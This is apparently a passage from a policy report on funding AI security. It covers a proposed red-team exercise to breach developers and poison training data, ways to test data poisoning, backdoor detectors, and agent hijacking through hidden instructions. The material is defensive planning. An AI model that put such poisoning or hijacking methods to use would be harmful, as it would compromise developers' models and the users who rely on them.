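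Banerjee and Aarne model their red-team proposal on Eligible Receiver, a classified American exercise from 1997. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA) simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. Even these unsophisticated attacks showed that the defences were inadequate. Banerjee and Aarne credit the exercise with prompting the creation of the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command.

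It is a good precedent for breaking into computer networks but a weaker one for poisoning training data. Intruders know at once whether they have got in, but someone who poisons a dataset has to wait until a model has trained on it and then test the model to find out whether the attack worked.

Banerjee and Aarne would divide the work because few people are expert in both kinds of attack. Intelligence staff would try to reach a company's training data, computers and development systems. Private security firms would try to poison a model, using access the organisers gave them at the start. They would attack a separate copy of the company's training system, since damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The first rounds would give the attackers full access and knowledge of the defences, and later rounds would remove these advantages one at a time. That would show roughly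 how much protection a company needs before its staff can catch the attack.

Dividing the exercise could give a misleading result. Suppose the intelligence teams get into 40 per cent of companies, and the security firms succeed in half their attempts to poison a model. Multiplying the two gives a 20 per cent chance of a complete attack. But if the intelligence teams usually reach only office computers, while the security firms started with control of the training data, the true chance is much lower. The organisers would need to give the security firms the kind of access that the intelligence teams gained.

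The programme would grow in stages:

| Stage | Companies | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | One or two | Voluntary |
| Year two | Two or three more | Voluntary |
| Year three | Leading developers with large federal contracts, or designated as critical infrastructure | Possibly compulsory |

The America First Policy Institute proposes similar but voluntary exercises, led by the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Voluntary exercises would be quicker to arrange, but the companies with the weakest security have the most reason not to take part.

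Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test attacks that poison pre-training data. Later training might remove the planted behaviour, so the organisers would have to follow a model through every stage of training to judge the attack. If they did that with a real model, the company could lose its training run.

Testing the steps separately would avoid some of this difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest elsewhere that developers plant known bad samples to check whether their filters catch them. A red team could put harmless, marked pages on the web, count how many reach the company's dataset, and remove them before training. It could separately poison small models and put them through the company's normal post-training, much as Hu and colleagues did with their computer-operating models. The two results would give a rough estimate of the danger, although a small model might not behave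 like a large one.

Other experts also rate red-teaming highly. Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-level exercises second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team services and helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. The authors disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Banerjee and Aarne separately reached a similar recommendation, but the case for red-teaming would be stronger if those running the pilot had to publish how often their attacks succeeded.

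### Poisoning or other security needs

Money for work on poisoning could instead fund defences against agent hijacking through hidden instructions, or against the theft of models. Both threats have better evidence behind them. The America First Policy Institute cites research in which every leading model tested could be hijacked. IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence in February 2026 of campaigns by Chinese AI companies to extract the abilities of American models. Experts' lists of priorities include both threats. Two of the top ten areas in Gekker and colleagues' ranking are hardware protections for a model's parameters, and the first part of Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) is about protecting agents from outside attack.

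An invented example shows how a funder might compare them. A monitor for agents and a backdoor detector cost the same. The monitor would prevent $60 million of harm from hijacking, plus $20 million if poisoning is a real threat. The detector would prevent $100 million of harm if poisoning is a real threat, but only $10 million, from natural flaws, if it isn't. If $p$ is the probability that the threat is real, the detector is the better buy when

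$$10 + 90p > 60 + 20p$$

This requires $p$ to be above about 71 per cent, which would be hard to defend on current evidence. But companies have their own reasons to stop hijacking, because customers notice when an agent leaks their files. If companies would achieve half of the monitor's benefits without public help, a grant for the monitor adds only the other half. The right-hand side then falls to $30 + 10p$, and the detector is the better choice whenever $p$ is above 25 per cent.

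The best reason to fund work on data poisoning separately is that it is neglected. The same reasoning counts against large grants for preventing model theft, since developers already have a reason to protect their own property. However, a foreign army that acquired a stolen model could harm many other people.

An agency with a small budget should start with defences that address several threats. Controls on who can access a training cluster protect the model's parameters from thieves and the training data from saboteurs. Monitors for agents can stop hijacking as well as backdoors. Backdoor detectors and tracing tools need separate funding, because a general security programme could easily spend its whole budget on attacks that people already see.

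### People, computing power and access

Even a well-chosen project can fail for lack of people. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* identifies a shortage of experienced staff as the main obstacle to AI infrastructure security, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend training programmes for AI security more broadly. The right combination of skills is also scarce. Musser and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often study unrealistic attacks, such as changing individual pixels in an image, and want them to work more closely with cybersecurity specialists.

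Programme managers matter especially at agencies like DARPA and IARPA, where they shape the research and choose the teams. Banerjee and Aarne want three managers with good records in machine learning and security, one for each of their programmes. They suggest an office in the San Francisco Bay Area for people who won't move east, and part-time posts of one or two days a week. These posts would attract researchers who can't leave their jobs, but a manager who spent the other days at an AI company could end up directing public money towards that company's problems. The agency would need to keep such managers out of decisions that affect their employers. Kraprayoon's fellowship could also supply programme managers, but more slowly, as its best grant managers move on to larger programmes.

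Computing power limits how much a test can prove. TrojAI's first round for large language models had only 12 hidden models. If a detector caught all of 60 poisoned models, its sponsors could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of similar backdoors. They would also want 60 clean models to measure false alarms. At the earlier estimate of $28,000 to train a 13-billion-parameter model, all 120 would cost about $3.4 million. A national programme could afford that, but few university grants could. Fine-tuning copies of one open-weight model would be much cheaper, but the models would be less varied.

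Researchers need some things from companies that money can't buy. Credits for a commercial chatbot are enough to study hijacking, but a backdoor detector usually needs the model's parameters, and tracing needs the training data too. Banerjee and Aarne propose agreements for companies to share both, and placements of 6 to 12 months for company researchers on government projects. If a company considers these files too valuable to share, government researchers could send it their detector, much as TrojAI's teams sent theirs to NIST, and receive only the results. An independent tester would have to choose the models and supervise the run, because the company could otherwise test only models it expected to pass.
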